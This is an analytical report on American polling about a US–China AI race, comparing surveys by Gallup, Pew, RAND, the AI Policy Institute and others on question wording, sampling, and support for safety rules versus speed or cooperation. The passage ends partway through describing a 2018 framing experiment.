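# What Americans think about a US–China AI race and about cooperation on AI

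## The surveys and the questions they ask

Since 2018, survey organizations have asked Americans about the competition between the United States and China to build the most advanced artificial intelligence, which politicians and journalists usually call the AI race. "AI arms race" refers more narrowly to competition in military and security uses of AI, though many people use the two phrases interchangeably. News reports often quote the polls as if they all measured how hawkish Americans are about the race.

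Answers can seem to contradict each other, even within a single survey. In April and May 2025, the polling company Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit, surveyed 3,128 adults (Uchida, 2025, *Key takeaways on Americans’ use and knowledge of and trust in AI*). *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 85% agreed that a global competition for the most advanced AI had already begun, and 79% called it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Yet 80% said the government should keep its rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, while 9% preferred speed. Many also favored cooperation: 42% wanted the country to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% with a few of its closest allies, and 14% alone.

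If 79% of a sample want the United States to lead and 80% would keep the safety rules, at least 59% must have given both answers. A person can consistently believe that a competition is under way, hope that the United States wins it, and oppose weakening safety rules to achieve that. The preference for cooperation is also compatible with wanting to win, because Gallup asked about working with allies, which is one way of competing with China.

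### Five different questions

A respondent who says an AI race exists does not necessarily want to take part in it. Gallup's question on whether one exists was about global competition and did not single out China. Other pollsters assume there is a race. American Compass, a conservative think tank, reported in 2026 on how many Americans think "winning the AI race" is important. A respondent who sees no race has no good answer to a question like that.

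Pollsters also measure the perceived leader, meaning the country a respondent believes is more advanced in AI. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026), which gives the survey's questions and overall percentages, lists four possible answers: the United States is more advanced than China, China is more advanced than the United States, the two are about equal, or not sure. Gallup instead asked whether the United States was moving ahead of other countries, keeping pace or falling behind, so its question is about direction and compares the United States with the whole world. Someone who thinks the United States leads but is losing ground could answer "falling behind" to Gallup and still name the United States to Pew.

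Pew asked how important it is, "if at all," for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, with five answers from "extremely" to "not at all" important. The research organization RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) used a scale from 0, meaning unimportant, to 10, meaning "critical to U.S. national interest." A 7 on RAND's scale has no exact equivalent on Pew's. Neither question mentions a trade-off, so respondents can call leadership important without giving anything up for it.

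Trade-off questions make people choose between two goods, so the answers depend heavily on which downside the question mentions. The polling company Change Research asked voters such a question twice, but with different downsides to stricter rules. In March 2025, the downside was that American companies might become less competitive globally. In April 2026, it was that the country might lose its lead to China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, treats the two results as one consistent pattern, but a voter could reasonably accept one downside and not the other, so the results don't establish a trend. The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that polls on AI regulation, used a third downside in June 2024. TIME reported that its question set "taking a careful controlled approach" against moving as fast as possible to be the first country with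 extremely powerful AI. The question also gave people a reason to choose the careful approach, which was that it would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries.

Finally, answers about cooperation are hard to interpret unless the question names the partner. In 2018 the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford, asked about cooperating with China to avoid the dangers of an AI arms race. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) instead asked about working "with other countries" on shared safety standards. Respondents first read arguments for and against the proposal. The argument for it mentioned coordinating with allies, and the argument against it was that adversaries like China would keep developing AI without restrictions. Support for this proposal is therefore not evidence of support for a deal with China.

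The form of a question can affect the answer as much as its subject. In a forced choice, respondents pick one of two opposed positions, usually with "not sure" as a third answer. One such item in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll offers a choice between a focus on "AI opportunity" and a focus on "AI safety review." The safety option lists cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks and threats to critical infrastructure, but the opportunity option has no matching list of what the country might lose by going slowly. An agree/disagree item is even more one-sided because it presents only one statement. The same poll used this form for the claim that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. Some people tend to agree with any statement a pollster presents, so high agreement on such an item is weaker evidence than an equal share in a forced choice.

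A survey experiment can measure these effects. The pollster gives randomly chosen groups different texts before asking them the same question, and can then attribute differences in their answers to the texts. The Center for the Governance of AI did this in 2018 with a text on the risks of a US–China arms race, a nationalist message and a message about AI as a threat to humanity.

### Who ran the surveys

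Two of the sponsors have a clear interest in the subject, and their positions differ. TIME describes the AI Policy Institute as an advocate of "a more cautious path" in AI development, although the institute calls its research independent. The Special Competitive Studies Project, founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, works to strengthen American competitiveness in AI and other technologies. A sponsor with an interest in the subject can still run a sound poll. The institute publishes the full wording of its June 2026 questions, so readers can check them for slant, as with the forced choice above.

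The other surveys come from organizations that do not declare a side. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) describes Pew as a "nonadvocacy" organization that takes no policy positions. RAND calls itself nonpartisan and paid for the 2025 study out of its operating income and philanthropic gifts. The Center for the Governance of AI studies how governments and companies should manage AI, but its January 2019 report on the 2018 survey mainly presents the results and calls them "more suggestive than conclusive." Change Research published its own polls. Swartz names no outside client and does not explain how the company recruited respondents.

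Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project surveyed Americans on the subject again in June 2026, and Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) is based on that survey. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) and the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) are each based on the organization's own survey from the same month.

| Survey | Field dates | Sample | Panel | Sponsor |
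|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for the Governance of AI, with YouGov | June 6–14, 2018 | 2,000 adults | Opt-in | The center |
| AI Policy Institute, as reported by TIME | Late June 2024 | 1,040 voters | Not given | The institute |
| RAND | Spring 2025 | 2,000 adults | Mainly probability | RAND |
| Change Research, from Swartz | March 23–28, 2025 | 2,299 registered voters | Not given | The company |
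| Gallup, from Uchida | April–May 2025 | 3,128 adults | Probability | Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project |
| Change Research, from Swartz | April 3–7, 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Not given | The company |
| AI Policy Institute | June 10–11, 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Opt-in | The institute |
| Pew Research Center | June 22–28, 2026 | 3,488 adults | Probability | Pew |
| Gallup | June 2026 | 3,152 adults | Web survey, panel not named | Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project |

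### How the respondents got there

A probability panel is a standing group of respondents whom a pollster recruited at random from the population. According to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026), Pew draws households at random from a Postal Service address file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, writes to them, and invites the adult with the next birthday. It interviews people without internet access by telephone. Gallup recruits its panel through random telephone numbers or addresses. RAND's American Life Panel also draws addresses at random, according to RAND's *Frequently Asked Questions*, though Pollard and Baird (2017), in *The RAND American Life Panel*, say only that RAND recruited it "primarily" by probability methods.

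Few of the people Pew selects at random end up taking the survey. 12% of households answered the recruitment survey, 74% of those then invited joined the panel, 40% of the joiners were still active in June 2026, and 86% of the members sampled completed the survey. Multiplying these rates gives a cumulative response rate of 3%. Pew weights the answers to correct for the missing 97%, counting some respondents more and others less until the sample resembles the population.

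Members of an opt-in panel sign up for surveys themselves, so making the sample representative depends almost entirely on weighting. YouGov ran the 2018 survey, and its *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes its panel as opt-in. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's methodology, YouGov interviewed 2,387 people for the 2018 study and kept the 2,000 who best matched a random selection of census respondents on gender, age, race and education. It then weighted those 2,000 on several factors, including their 2016 presidential vote. The center calls the resulting sample nationally representative, as Gallup and RAND call theirs. The phrase refers to the sample's makeup after adjustment, not to how the pollster recruited people.

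The surveys also aim to represent different groups. Surveys of adults include people who are not citizens, are not registered or never vote. Registered voters are a smaller group, and likely voters, a category each pollster defines for itself, are smaller still. In the AI Policy Institute's weighted results for June 2026, 95% said they had voted in the 2024 election. Only 823 of the 1,007 respondents received a follow-up question meant for people who had voted, so the weighting seems to have reduced nonvoters from about 18% of the people interviewed to about 5% of the result. That may be sensible for predicting an election, but voters are older on average than nonvoters. Where opinion varies with age, a poll of likely voters and a poll of adults will therefore differ even if nobody has changed their mind.

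### Margin of error

The margin of error is an estimate of how far a result may be from the true figure only because the pollster surveyed a sample instead of everyone. For a simple random sample of n people, the usual 95% margin is widest when a result is near 50%, where it is 1.96 × √(0.25/n). With n = 1,007, this is about 3.1 percentage points.

The AI Policy Institute reports a margin of error of ±4.2 points for its poll of 1,007 likely voters. By the same formula, a simple random sample of about 544 people, or (0.98/0.042)², would be equally precise. Weighting probably explains the difference, because a result effectively rests on fewer people when some respondents count for much more than others. The ratio of 1,007 to 544 is the design effect, here about 1.85, which is high but not extreme. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) gives a design effect of 1.68 for a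 probability survey of 1,330 adults, with a margin of ±3.5 points.

Results for subgroups are less precise. The institute's poll includes about 339 Republicans. If the poll's design effect of 1.85 also applies to them, their margin of error is roughly ±7 points, and a party gap of five or six points could easily be due to chance. Pew surveyed 1,513 Republicans and Republican leaners and reports a margin of ±2.8 points for that group.

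For an opt-in panel, even the figure of 544 is only approximate. The formula assumes a random sample, but these respondents signed up, and the chance that any given American would do so is unknown. The margin therefore holds only if, after weighting, panel members think like everyone else of the same gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote. This is somewhat doubtful for questions about AI, because people who take web surveys may well be more comfortable with technology than other people. Pew weights by frequency of internet use, but the institute does not list it among its weighting targets. In its defense, the institute cites a 2023 test in which YouGov repeated some of its questions and got similar results. But YouGov's panel is also opt-in, so the test cannot rule out a bias that both panels share.

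A poll's margin of error does not account for error from question wording, whatever kind of panel it uses. Pew warns that wording and practical difficulties can add error beyond the sampling margin.

### The political setting

In 2018, talk of an "AI arms race" was common enough for the Center for the Governance of AI to write survey questions about it. The Trump administration made the broader phrase official policy in July 2025 with its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, which describes the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. A year later Trump was still saying that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win," according to Seth and Quaggin's *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*. By then he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had met in Beijing, in May 2026, and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, as Xinhua's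 *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for handling AI incidents, though the summit as a whole produced no major breakthrough, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. All nine surveys in the table predate the September agreement, and only the three from June 2026 came after the Beijing meeting.

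## Whether Americans see a race, and who they think is ahead

### Whether there is a race

The most direct evidence that Americans see a race comes from Gallup's 2025 survey, in which 85% agreed that there was already a global competition for the most advanced AI. The statement, as Vigers and Lall paraphrase it, didn't mention China or use the word "race," so someone picturing competition among companies from many countries could agree as easily as someone thinking only of China. The agree/disagree format may also have raised the figure.

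It is unclear whether the share has changed since then, because the published highlights of Gallup's June 2026 survey include no new figure on competition between countries.

Two other surveys named China, but their questions presupposed the competition. In 2018 the Center for the Governance of AI showed each respondent five policy problems chosen at random from a list of 13 (the questionnaire is in *Appendix B* of its report). Respondents who saw the problem about China first read that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning," then read a warning about accidents such as a rapid, automated escalation involving nuclear weapons. They then estimated how likely the problem was to affect large numbers of people in the United States within ten years.

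The 766 people who saw the text chose from seven ranges, such as 60–80%. The mean answer was 60%, counting each range as its midpoint and leaving out the 15% who did not know and the 3% who skipped the question. Of all respondents, 44% put the chance above 60%, and 19% put it below 40%. By the same calculation, the mean was about 70% for AI surveillance that violates privacy and 54% for autonomous weapons, so the arms race ranked well below the top of the list.

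This is a forecast of harm, so it doesn't show whether respondents thought a race was already under way. Someone who was sure of a race could still give a low answer because they expected it to affect few people. Respondents who gave a high answer may not have believed in a race before the survey, where they had just read that analysts did.

In the more recent survey, from February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked what impact AI would have over the next ten years on "U.S. competition with China." Only 5% expected a positive impact, 43% expected a negative one, 22% chose the middle answer and 30% were not sure. The center asked the same question about 12 other subjects, some of them in a later wave, and none drew fewer positive answers or more "not sure" answers. It is hard to tell whether the 43% thought AI would help China win or make the rivalry more dangerous for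 both countries.

None of these items directly measures whether Americans think the United States and China are racing to build AI. Most would probably say they are, given the 85%, but that is an inference.

### Who is ahead

In its 2018 survey, the Center for the Governance of AI asked a random half of its sample to rate AI research and development in the United States, and the other half to rate China's, "compared with other industrialized countries." No one was asked to compare the two countries directly. According to the report's chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, 10% rated American AI research the best in the world and 36% rated it above average, for a total of 46%. For China, the figures were 7% and 45%, for a total of 52%.

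Each half of the sample had about 1,000 people. With two simple random samples of that size, chance can easily produce a gap of up to 4.4 points, and weighting widens that range. The six-point gap is therefore weak evidence that Americans rated China higher, but better evidence that they saw no clear American lead.

The center thought the public underrated both countries. In the 2017 figures it cited, 42% of the world's AI companies were American and 23% were Chinese, the two highest shares. It suggested press coverage of China catching up as one possible reason. It also noted that Americans are modest about their country's science in general. In an earlier survey, 15% of the public called American scientific achievements the best in the world, compared with 45% of scientists. The low rating for American AI may therefore mostly reflect this general modesty rather than views about AI in particular.

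Vigers and Lall report that in a 2025 Gallup survey, 22% of respondents thought the United States was falling behind other countries in AI development, 12% thought it was moving ahead, 34% thought it was keeping pace and 32% were unsure.

Pew Research Center asked for a direct comparison in June 2026. Its question began "Overall, when it comes to developing artificial intelligence (AI), do you think..." and continued with the possible answers. China was more advanced according to 36% of respondents and the United States according to 12%, while 18% thought the two were about equal and 33% were not sure. Pew also published the results for several groups:

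| Group | U.S. more advanced | About equal | China more advanced | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 12% | 18% | 36% | 33% |
| Men | 18% | 22% | 31% | 29% |
| Women | 7% | 14% | 41% | 37% |
| Republicans and leaners | 17% | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| Democrats and leaners | 9% | 16% | 43% | 32% |
| Use AI chatbots | 16% | 20% | 36% | 28% |
| Do not use AI chatbots | 9% | 16% | 36% | 38% |

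Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to be unsure, but Democrats were 13 points more likely to name China as ahead. The gap could reflect how each party's supporters feel about the country under a Republican president, who that June said "we are leading China by a lot," but Pew's data can't confirm this. Chatbot users were ten points less likely than other people to be unsure and somewhat more likely to name the United States or call the countries equal, but they were exactly as likely to name China. Using chatbots, most of which presumably come from American companies, therefore does not seem to go with a lower opinion of China's position.

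These beliefs about the technology may be wrong. At about the time of Pew's survey, the top Chinese models on Code Arena, which ranks AI models on web development tasks, were eighth and ninth, according to *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust*. Models from the American company Anthropic held the other eight places in the top ten. One ranking isn't enough to show who is more advanced, but it doesn't support the idea that China was clearly ahead.

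### Why another poll found the opposite

A week before Pew began its interviews, Politico reported on a poll in which Americans still ranked their own country first in AI. The British research firm Public First, which has no connection to the Anthropic-backed political group Public First Action (GZERO Media, 2026), had surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that just over half of the American respondents saw the United States as the dominant AI power. *Consensus Grows That China Is Crushing the United States at AI* (Wilkins) gives the figures as 51% for the United States, 24% for China and 25% "don't know."

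Most of the coverage was about the other countries, and some of it was careless. Respondents put China first in 11 of the 15 countries, and the United States first only in Japan, India, Vietnam and the United States itself. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reported "a clear majority" for China in each of the 11. But Wilkins puts China below 50% in four of them: 40% in Canada and France, 44% in Britain and 49% in Mexico. Wilkins also describes nearly half of Americans as "down on" their own country's AI, although about half of those people had only said they did not know.

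Among Americans who named one country as the leader, 68% chose the United States in the Public First poll, but only 25% did in Pew's poll from the same month.

Differences in the answer options explain some of the gap between the two surveys. Public First's three figures add up to 100%, so respondents apparently could not say that the countries were equal, as 18% did in Pew's survey. Public First also had fewer undecided people, 25% against Pew's 33%. But even if all of Pew's "equal" answers and the eight-point difference in undecided people went to the United States, Pew's figure for the United States would rise from 12% to 38%, still 13 points below Public First's.

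That assumption is generous, and it doesn't explain the figures for China. When a pollster removes an answer such as "equal," the people who would have chosen it have to choose another, so the share naming China should stay the same or rise. But that share was 12 points lower in the Public First poll than in Pew's.

Chance is not a plausible explanation either. If Public First split its sample about equally between countries, it surveyed about 1,200 Americans, which gives a margin of error of about three points before weighting.

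The results may also differ because Public First reached different kinds of people. For example, people who answer online surveys may use AI more than others do. But in Pew's survey, even chatbot users named China more than twice as often as the United States. Men and Republicans, the groups most favorable to the United States, also named China more often. Changing the balance of men and women, of the parties, or of users and nonusers therefore could not turn Pew's result into Public First's. Any difference in the samples that explains the gap would have to involve something that Pew's published groups do not capture.

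The remaining possible explanations for the difference between the Pew and Public First results are the wording and the questions that came before it. Pew asked which country was more "advanced" in "developing" AI. Press reports variously describe Public First's question as being about dominance, who is leading, and "capability and innovation." Respondents might well think of large American companies when asked who dominates AI, and of Chinese factories and robots when asked who is more advanced. This is a guess, and checking it would require the full Public First questionnaire or an experiment that randomly assigned people to one of the two wordings.

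Pew found a three-to-one margin for China on who is ahead, while another poll found a two-to-one margin for the United States. Pew's result deserves more weight because Pew published its exact question and recruited respondents at random, but it is not enough on its own to show which country Americans think is ahead.

### Whether confidence has fallen

The 2018, 2025 and 2026 results don't establish a decline in how Americans see their country's position, because the surveys asked different questions. In 2018 the center had people rate one country at a time, and China did better than the United States by six points. In 2025 Gallup asked about movement relative to all other countries, and "falling behind" led "moving ahead" by ten points. In 2026 Pew asked people to compare the United States with China alone, and China led by 24 points.

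A person's answers to different polls could suggest a loss of confidence even if their opinion never changed. For example, someone who has believed since 2018 that China is first and the United States second could have rated American research "above average" that year, told Gallup that the United States was keeping pace, and then told Pew that China was ahead.

One older survey hints that views of who is ahead have really changed. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* cites a 2018 survey by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in which Americans expected China's AI to match America's in ten years. That suggests they thought China was behind at the time. In 2026, Pew found that three times as many people said China was ahead as said the United States was. But Brookings asked for a forecast, and the Public First poll points the other way.

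Pew's topline lists no earlier result for its question, so the June 2026 figures are a starting point and can't show a trend. So far, the surveys suggest only that many Americans doubt that their country is ahead and many don't know. The undecided share was 32% in Gallup's survey, 33% in Pew's and 25% in Public First's. It varied less between surveys than the figures for any particular country.

### The space race comparison

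In Gallup's 2025 survey, only 15% of Americans were confident that the United States would have the world's most advanced AI in a decade, according to Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025). Semafor compared this with a 1965 Gallup poll in which nearly half of Americans thought the United States was ahead of Russia in space.

The two questions are too different for the comparison to show much. In 1965 people judged who was ahead at the time, against a single rival. In 2025 they judged whether they were confident about American leadership ten years later, and someone who thought it likely but far from certain might reasonably not have called themselves confident. Semafor acknowledges that the two periods differ in many ways but doesn't mention the difference between the questions.

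A question about who is ahead today would be a closer match for the 1965 question. Pew found that 12% of Americans think the United States is ahead of China in AI, which would make the contrast with 1965 even sharper than Semafor's. But Public First puts the figure at 51%, which would mean Americans are about as confident as they were during the space race.

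## How much leading matters, and at what price

Most Americans would like the United States to lead in AI, whichever country they think is ahead. The size of the reported majority depends mainly on which answers a pollster counts as "important."

### How important it is to lead

Vigers and Lall report that 79% of Gallup's 2025 respondents called it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Pew Research Center's headline figure a year later was 43%, which counts only people who called American leadership "extremely" or "very" important. Another 34% called it "somewhat" important, bringing the total to 77%. If Gallup's 79% also includes people who considered it only somewhat important, the two surveys found nearly the same result.

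RAND's 2025 headline was that 72% rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10. A different cutoff would have produced a different headline, since 37% gave a 10, 56% gave at least an 8, and 85% gave at least a 5. RAND concluded that the public answers with "a resounding yes" when asked whether AI is a must-win competition. The 37% figure fits that conclusion better than the 72% does, because a 6 is only one step above the middle of the scale.

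The AI and China Survey from American Compass found a lower figure, which a different cut-point can't explain. In May 2026, YouGov asked 1,000 people, matched to resemble registered voters, how important it was to win the AI race with China. Winning was very important to 32% and somewhat important to 18%, a total of 50%. (The report's summary gives 54%, but its chart and text give 50%, which also fits the results by party.) Another 10% said winning was not important, 15% were not sure, and 25% chose an answer that the other pollsters did not offer: "AI is not a 'race,' everyone benefits from technological progress."

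Of the people who rated the importance of winning, 83% called it very or somewhat important, so the extra answer options probably account for most of the difference from Pew. The 25% is harder to interpret. Some of these people may reject the idea of a race, which Pew's question gave them no way to express. Others may have liked the idea that everyone benefits, but would have told Pew that American leadership was somewhat important.

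The differences between groups look more solid, because they appear on every scale. Pew's results by age and party were:

| Group | Extremely or very important | Somewhat important | Not too or not at all important |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 43% | 34% | 22% |
| Ages 18–29 | 26% | 37% | 36% |
| Ages 30–49 | 37% | 35% | 25% |
| Ages 50–64 | 51% | 33% | 16% |
| Ages 65 and over | 56% | 30% | 11% |
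| Republicans and leaners | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Democrats and leaners | 34% | 35% | 29% |

The party gap is 20 points in the first column and 17 points if "somewhat" is included. American Compass found that 64% of Republicans and 39% of Democrats called it important to win, a gap of 25 points. RAND also found that older respondents gave higher ratings.

A poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC shows how competing with China ranks against other goals, which the figures above do not. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China. That last figure is close to Pew's 43%, but the comparison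 shows that competition is a lower priority than human control.

A poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations, produced a similar ranking. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that more people supported AI guardrails and copyright protection than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. The coalition's members have jobs and copyrights to protect from AI, and the question about China concerned technology in general. People can also support both goals, although the headline presents them as competing.

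### Safety or speed

When pollsters make people choose between AI safety and faster development, most usually choose safety by a wide margin. In the best-known result, Gallup found that 80% preferred keeping safety and data security rules, while 9% preferred faster development. The rules had the support of 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans. As Vigers and Lall describe it, the question did not mention a foreign rival, so respondents could accept slower development without picturing China in the lead. Gallup also didn't say which rules it meant.

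Other pollsters mentioned competitors, but often in ways that favored the safety side. In a June 2024 AI Policy Institute poll reported by TIME, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred the "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be first. That approach included keeping dangerous tools from foreign adversaries, so even voters worried mainly about China had a good reason to choose it.

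In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 69% wanted the government to focus on safety review and 19% on AI opportunity. Republicans chose review by 62% to 23%. The question's introduction mentioned staying ahead of foreign competitors, but the opportunity option referred only to American companies developing AI quickly.

The speed option can also include drawbacks unrelated to safety. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) found that 58% prioritized helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, while 20% preferred incentives that would help America outcompete the rest of the world. But the second option also allowed tech companies "to profit while eliminating jobs in the US," so someone who cared a great deal about the race could still have rejected it.

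A Fox News poll from December 2025 had fewer of these problems. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten registered voters favored careful development to manage risks to the country, while two in ten favored rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. As Balara describes the options, each mentioned one benefit and no drawbacks. The pollsters drew their sample at random from a voter file. The result is good evidence that mentioning China is not enough to make most voters choose speed. It doesn't show what they would choose if they thought caution would put China ahead.

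Age patterns in the Fox polls suggest that China does matter to some voters. In December, voters under 30 were more likely than those 65 and over to favor the careful approach. In May 2026, Fox asked voters to choose between protecting the public interest and promoting innovation, apparently without mentioning China, and the pattern reversed. Protection was the choice of 88% of the oldest voters and 66% of the youngest (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Older voters may want safeguards more than younger voters do, but also be more willing to give them up for a lead over China. That would fit their answers to Pew, although the two Fox questions also differ in other ways.

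### When the price is China's lead

The majorities for safety shrink when pollsters present a Chinese lead as a possible result of caution. In March 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether limited or strict government regulation of AI companies was the bigger risk, and said strict regulations "might allow countries like China to become the world leader." More voters chose limited regulation (43%) than strict regulation (33%), with 23% not sure, even though the pollster named a specific danger only for strict regulation. Republicans were no more persuaded by the warning about China than Democrats were. Napolitan News Service's *39% Say AI is Good for America* (2026) reports that 48% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats saw limited regulation as the bigger risk.

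Change Research found more support for regulation. Swartz reports that a majority in its April 2026 poll chose stricter rules even if the US might lose its lead. The tradeoff in its March 2025 poll was milder. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* reports that 62% wanted "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation," while 20% wanted fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness, even at greater risk. Swartz describes a loss of competitiveness, which is not quite the same as slower innovation, so Swartz may be referring to another question in that survey.

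In 2025, majorities in both parties favored the stricter rules. For 2026, Swartz says only that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, so supporters may no longer have been a majority of Republicans. If so, possible reasons include the mention of China and a change of opinion.

Trump voters were divided when asked to choose between AI safeguards and beating China. According to Politico's *Poll* (2026), 54% of those who did not identify with the MAGA movement chose safe and well-regulated AI, "even if that means China develops faster." MAGA voters split evenly, 42% to 42%, between this option and beating China with fewer safeguards.

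These polls differ in too many ways to show how much mentioning China changes people's answers. A better test is to ask the same people the same question twice. *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024), from America's New Majority Project, describes such a survey, which the polling firm McLaughlin & Associates ran with Newt Gingrich's company Gingrich360 in May 2024. The pollsters asked 2,000 registered voters whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" or policies that limited its development. At first, 66% chose limits and 19% chose speed.

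The voters then read that a slowdown in the United States could hand world leadership in AI to China and its Communist Party. When asked which was the greater risk to Americans' safety, 43% named Chinese leadership in AI and 36% named rapid development at home. They then said whether they trusted the Chinese Communist Party and answered the original question again. Support for limits fell to 50%, and support for speed rose to 33%. The drop in support for limits was almost the same in both parties, from 66% to 50% among Republicans and from 64% to 50% among Democrats.

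This was not a survey experiment, because no comparison group answered twice without reading about China. Some people may have changed their answer because being asked again suggested that they should. The result still shows, as America's New Majority Project acknowledges, that raising the threat from China softened support for restrictions but left rapid development a minority position.

Support for AI weapons also rises when a question mentions others developing them. In August 2018, Brookings asked 2,000 adult internet users whether AI technologies should be developed for warfare, and 30% said yes and 39% no. When the question added that adversaries were already developing them, 45% said yes and 25% no. Gallup found nearly the same shift in 2025, when 39% supported American development of AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 53% supported it if other nations developed them first (Vigers and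 Lall, *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*).

Support for going ahead rose by 14 or 15 points in all three surveys. The similar size of the increases is probably partly coincidence, since building a weapon to answer an enemy's weapon differs from faster development in general. But the direction was consistent, and in each survey many people's views did not change.

The table compares the trade-off questions by how rivals entered them.

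| Survey | Role of foreign rivals in the question | Safety or limits | Speed or fewer rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025, from Vigers and Lall | None | 80% | 9% |
| America's New Majority Project, May 2024, first answer | None | 66% | 19% |
| Change Research, March 2025 | Competitiveness, as a benefit of fewer rules | 62% | 20% |
| Fox News, December 2025, from Balara | Staying ahead of China, as a benefit of speed | About 80% | About 20% |
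| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Staying ahead of competitors, in the introduction | 69% | 19% |
| America's New Majority Project, May 2024, second answer | A possible Chinese lead, in earlier questions | 50% | 33% |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | A possible Chinese lead, as a cost of strict rules | 43% | 33% |
| Politico, May 2026, MAGA Trump voters only | Faster Chinese development, as a cost of safety | 42% | 42% |

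When pollsters mentioned a Chinese lead as a downside of strict rules, they said only that the rules "might" or "could" cause it, or "potentially" cede the lead. None asked respondents whether they would accept a Chinese lead that was certain, so those who doubted the warning could choose safety without feeling that they were giving anything up.

### Rejecting the race, or seeking security another way

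These results could mean that voters reject racing. TIME read the 2024 poll this way, reporting that a large majority were skeptical of the argument that the United States should race ahead without domestic regulation to compete with China. The Fox result, the low ranking of competition in the AP-NORC poll, and the 25% who told YouGov that AI is not a race also support this reading.

Voters may instead want security from China but doubt that unregulated speed will provide it. In the same June 2026 poll that found 69% for safety review, the AI Policy Institute asked which of two goals mattered more in AI policy. 71% chose both keeping powerful AI from "America's enemies" and "maintaining America's strategic advantage", while 17% chose giving developers the freedom to innovate and bring AI's benefits to the public. Democrats (77%) and Republicans (74%) chose the security goal at similar rates.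 Together, the poll's totals imply that at least 40% of the whole sample chose both safety review and strategic advantage.

That 71% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the winning option combines two goals. A person could want to keep AI from enemies without caring whether America stays ahead. The alternative was freedom for developers, not safety, and developer freedom also lost in the question about safety review. Distrust of AI companies could explain both results, even if respondents have no settled view about China.

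Still, the second reading fits more of the evidence. In the 2024 poll, 50% wanted the United States to use its advantage in AI to stop any country from building a powerful system, and 23% wanted the United States to build one as fast as possible to outpace China. The more popular option also relies on American superiority, although TIME presents the result as a vote for caution. In March 2025, Change Research found that 65% thought preserving the lead over China was a worthwhile goal, including 53% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans. At least 27% of that sample must have wanted both the lead and strict rules.

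Many Americans have trouble accepting second place in the AI race for the sake of safety, so they do not simply reject the race. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a September 2026 Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet respondents split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk.

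## Cooperation: with whom, and on what terms

If the United States and China slowed AI development together, neither would have to fall behind for the sake of safety. Yet few pollsters have asked Americans about cooperating with China. Most questions about cooperation on AI concern allies or unnamed "other countries," and some present China as the adversary. The main exception is a 2018 experiment by the Center for the Governance of AI.

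### The 2018 arms-race experiment

All 2,000 respondents first read that an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. The center then randomly assigned them to four groups of about 500. The control group read nothing more, and each of the others read one further text, which *Appendix B* reproduces:

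- The nationalist text argued that the government should invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China, particularly for military use. It quoted a leaked memo that compared China's plans to the Manhattan Project.
- The war-risks text warned that both countries might rush to deploy military AI they could not control, with a possible escalation involving nuclear weapons. It quoted Elon Musk, who called competition for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war.
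- The common humanity text repeated that warning word for word but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking instead. He said that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization, but also that researchers could create it "for the good of the world."

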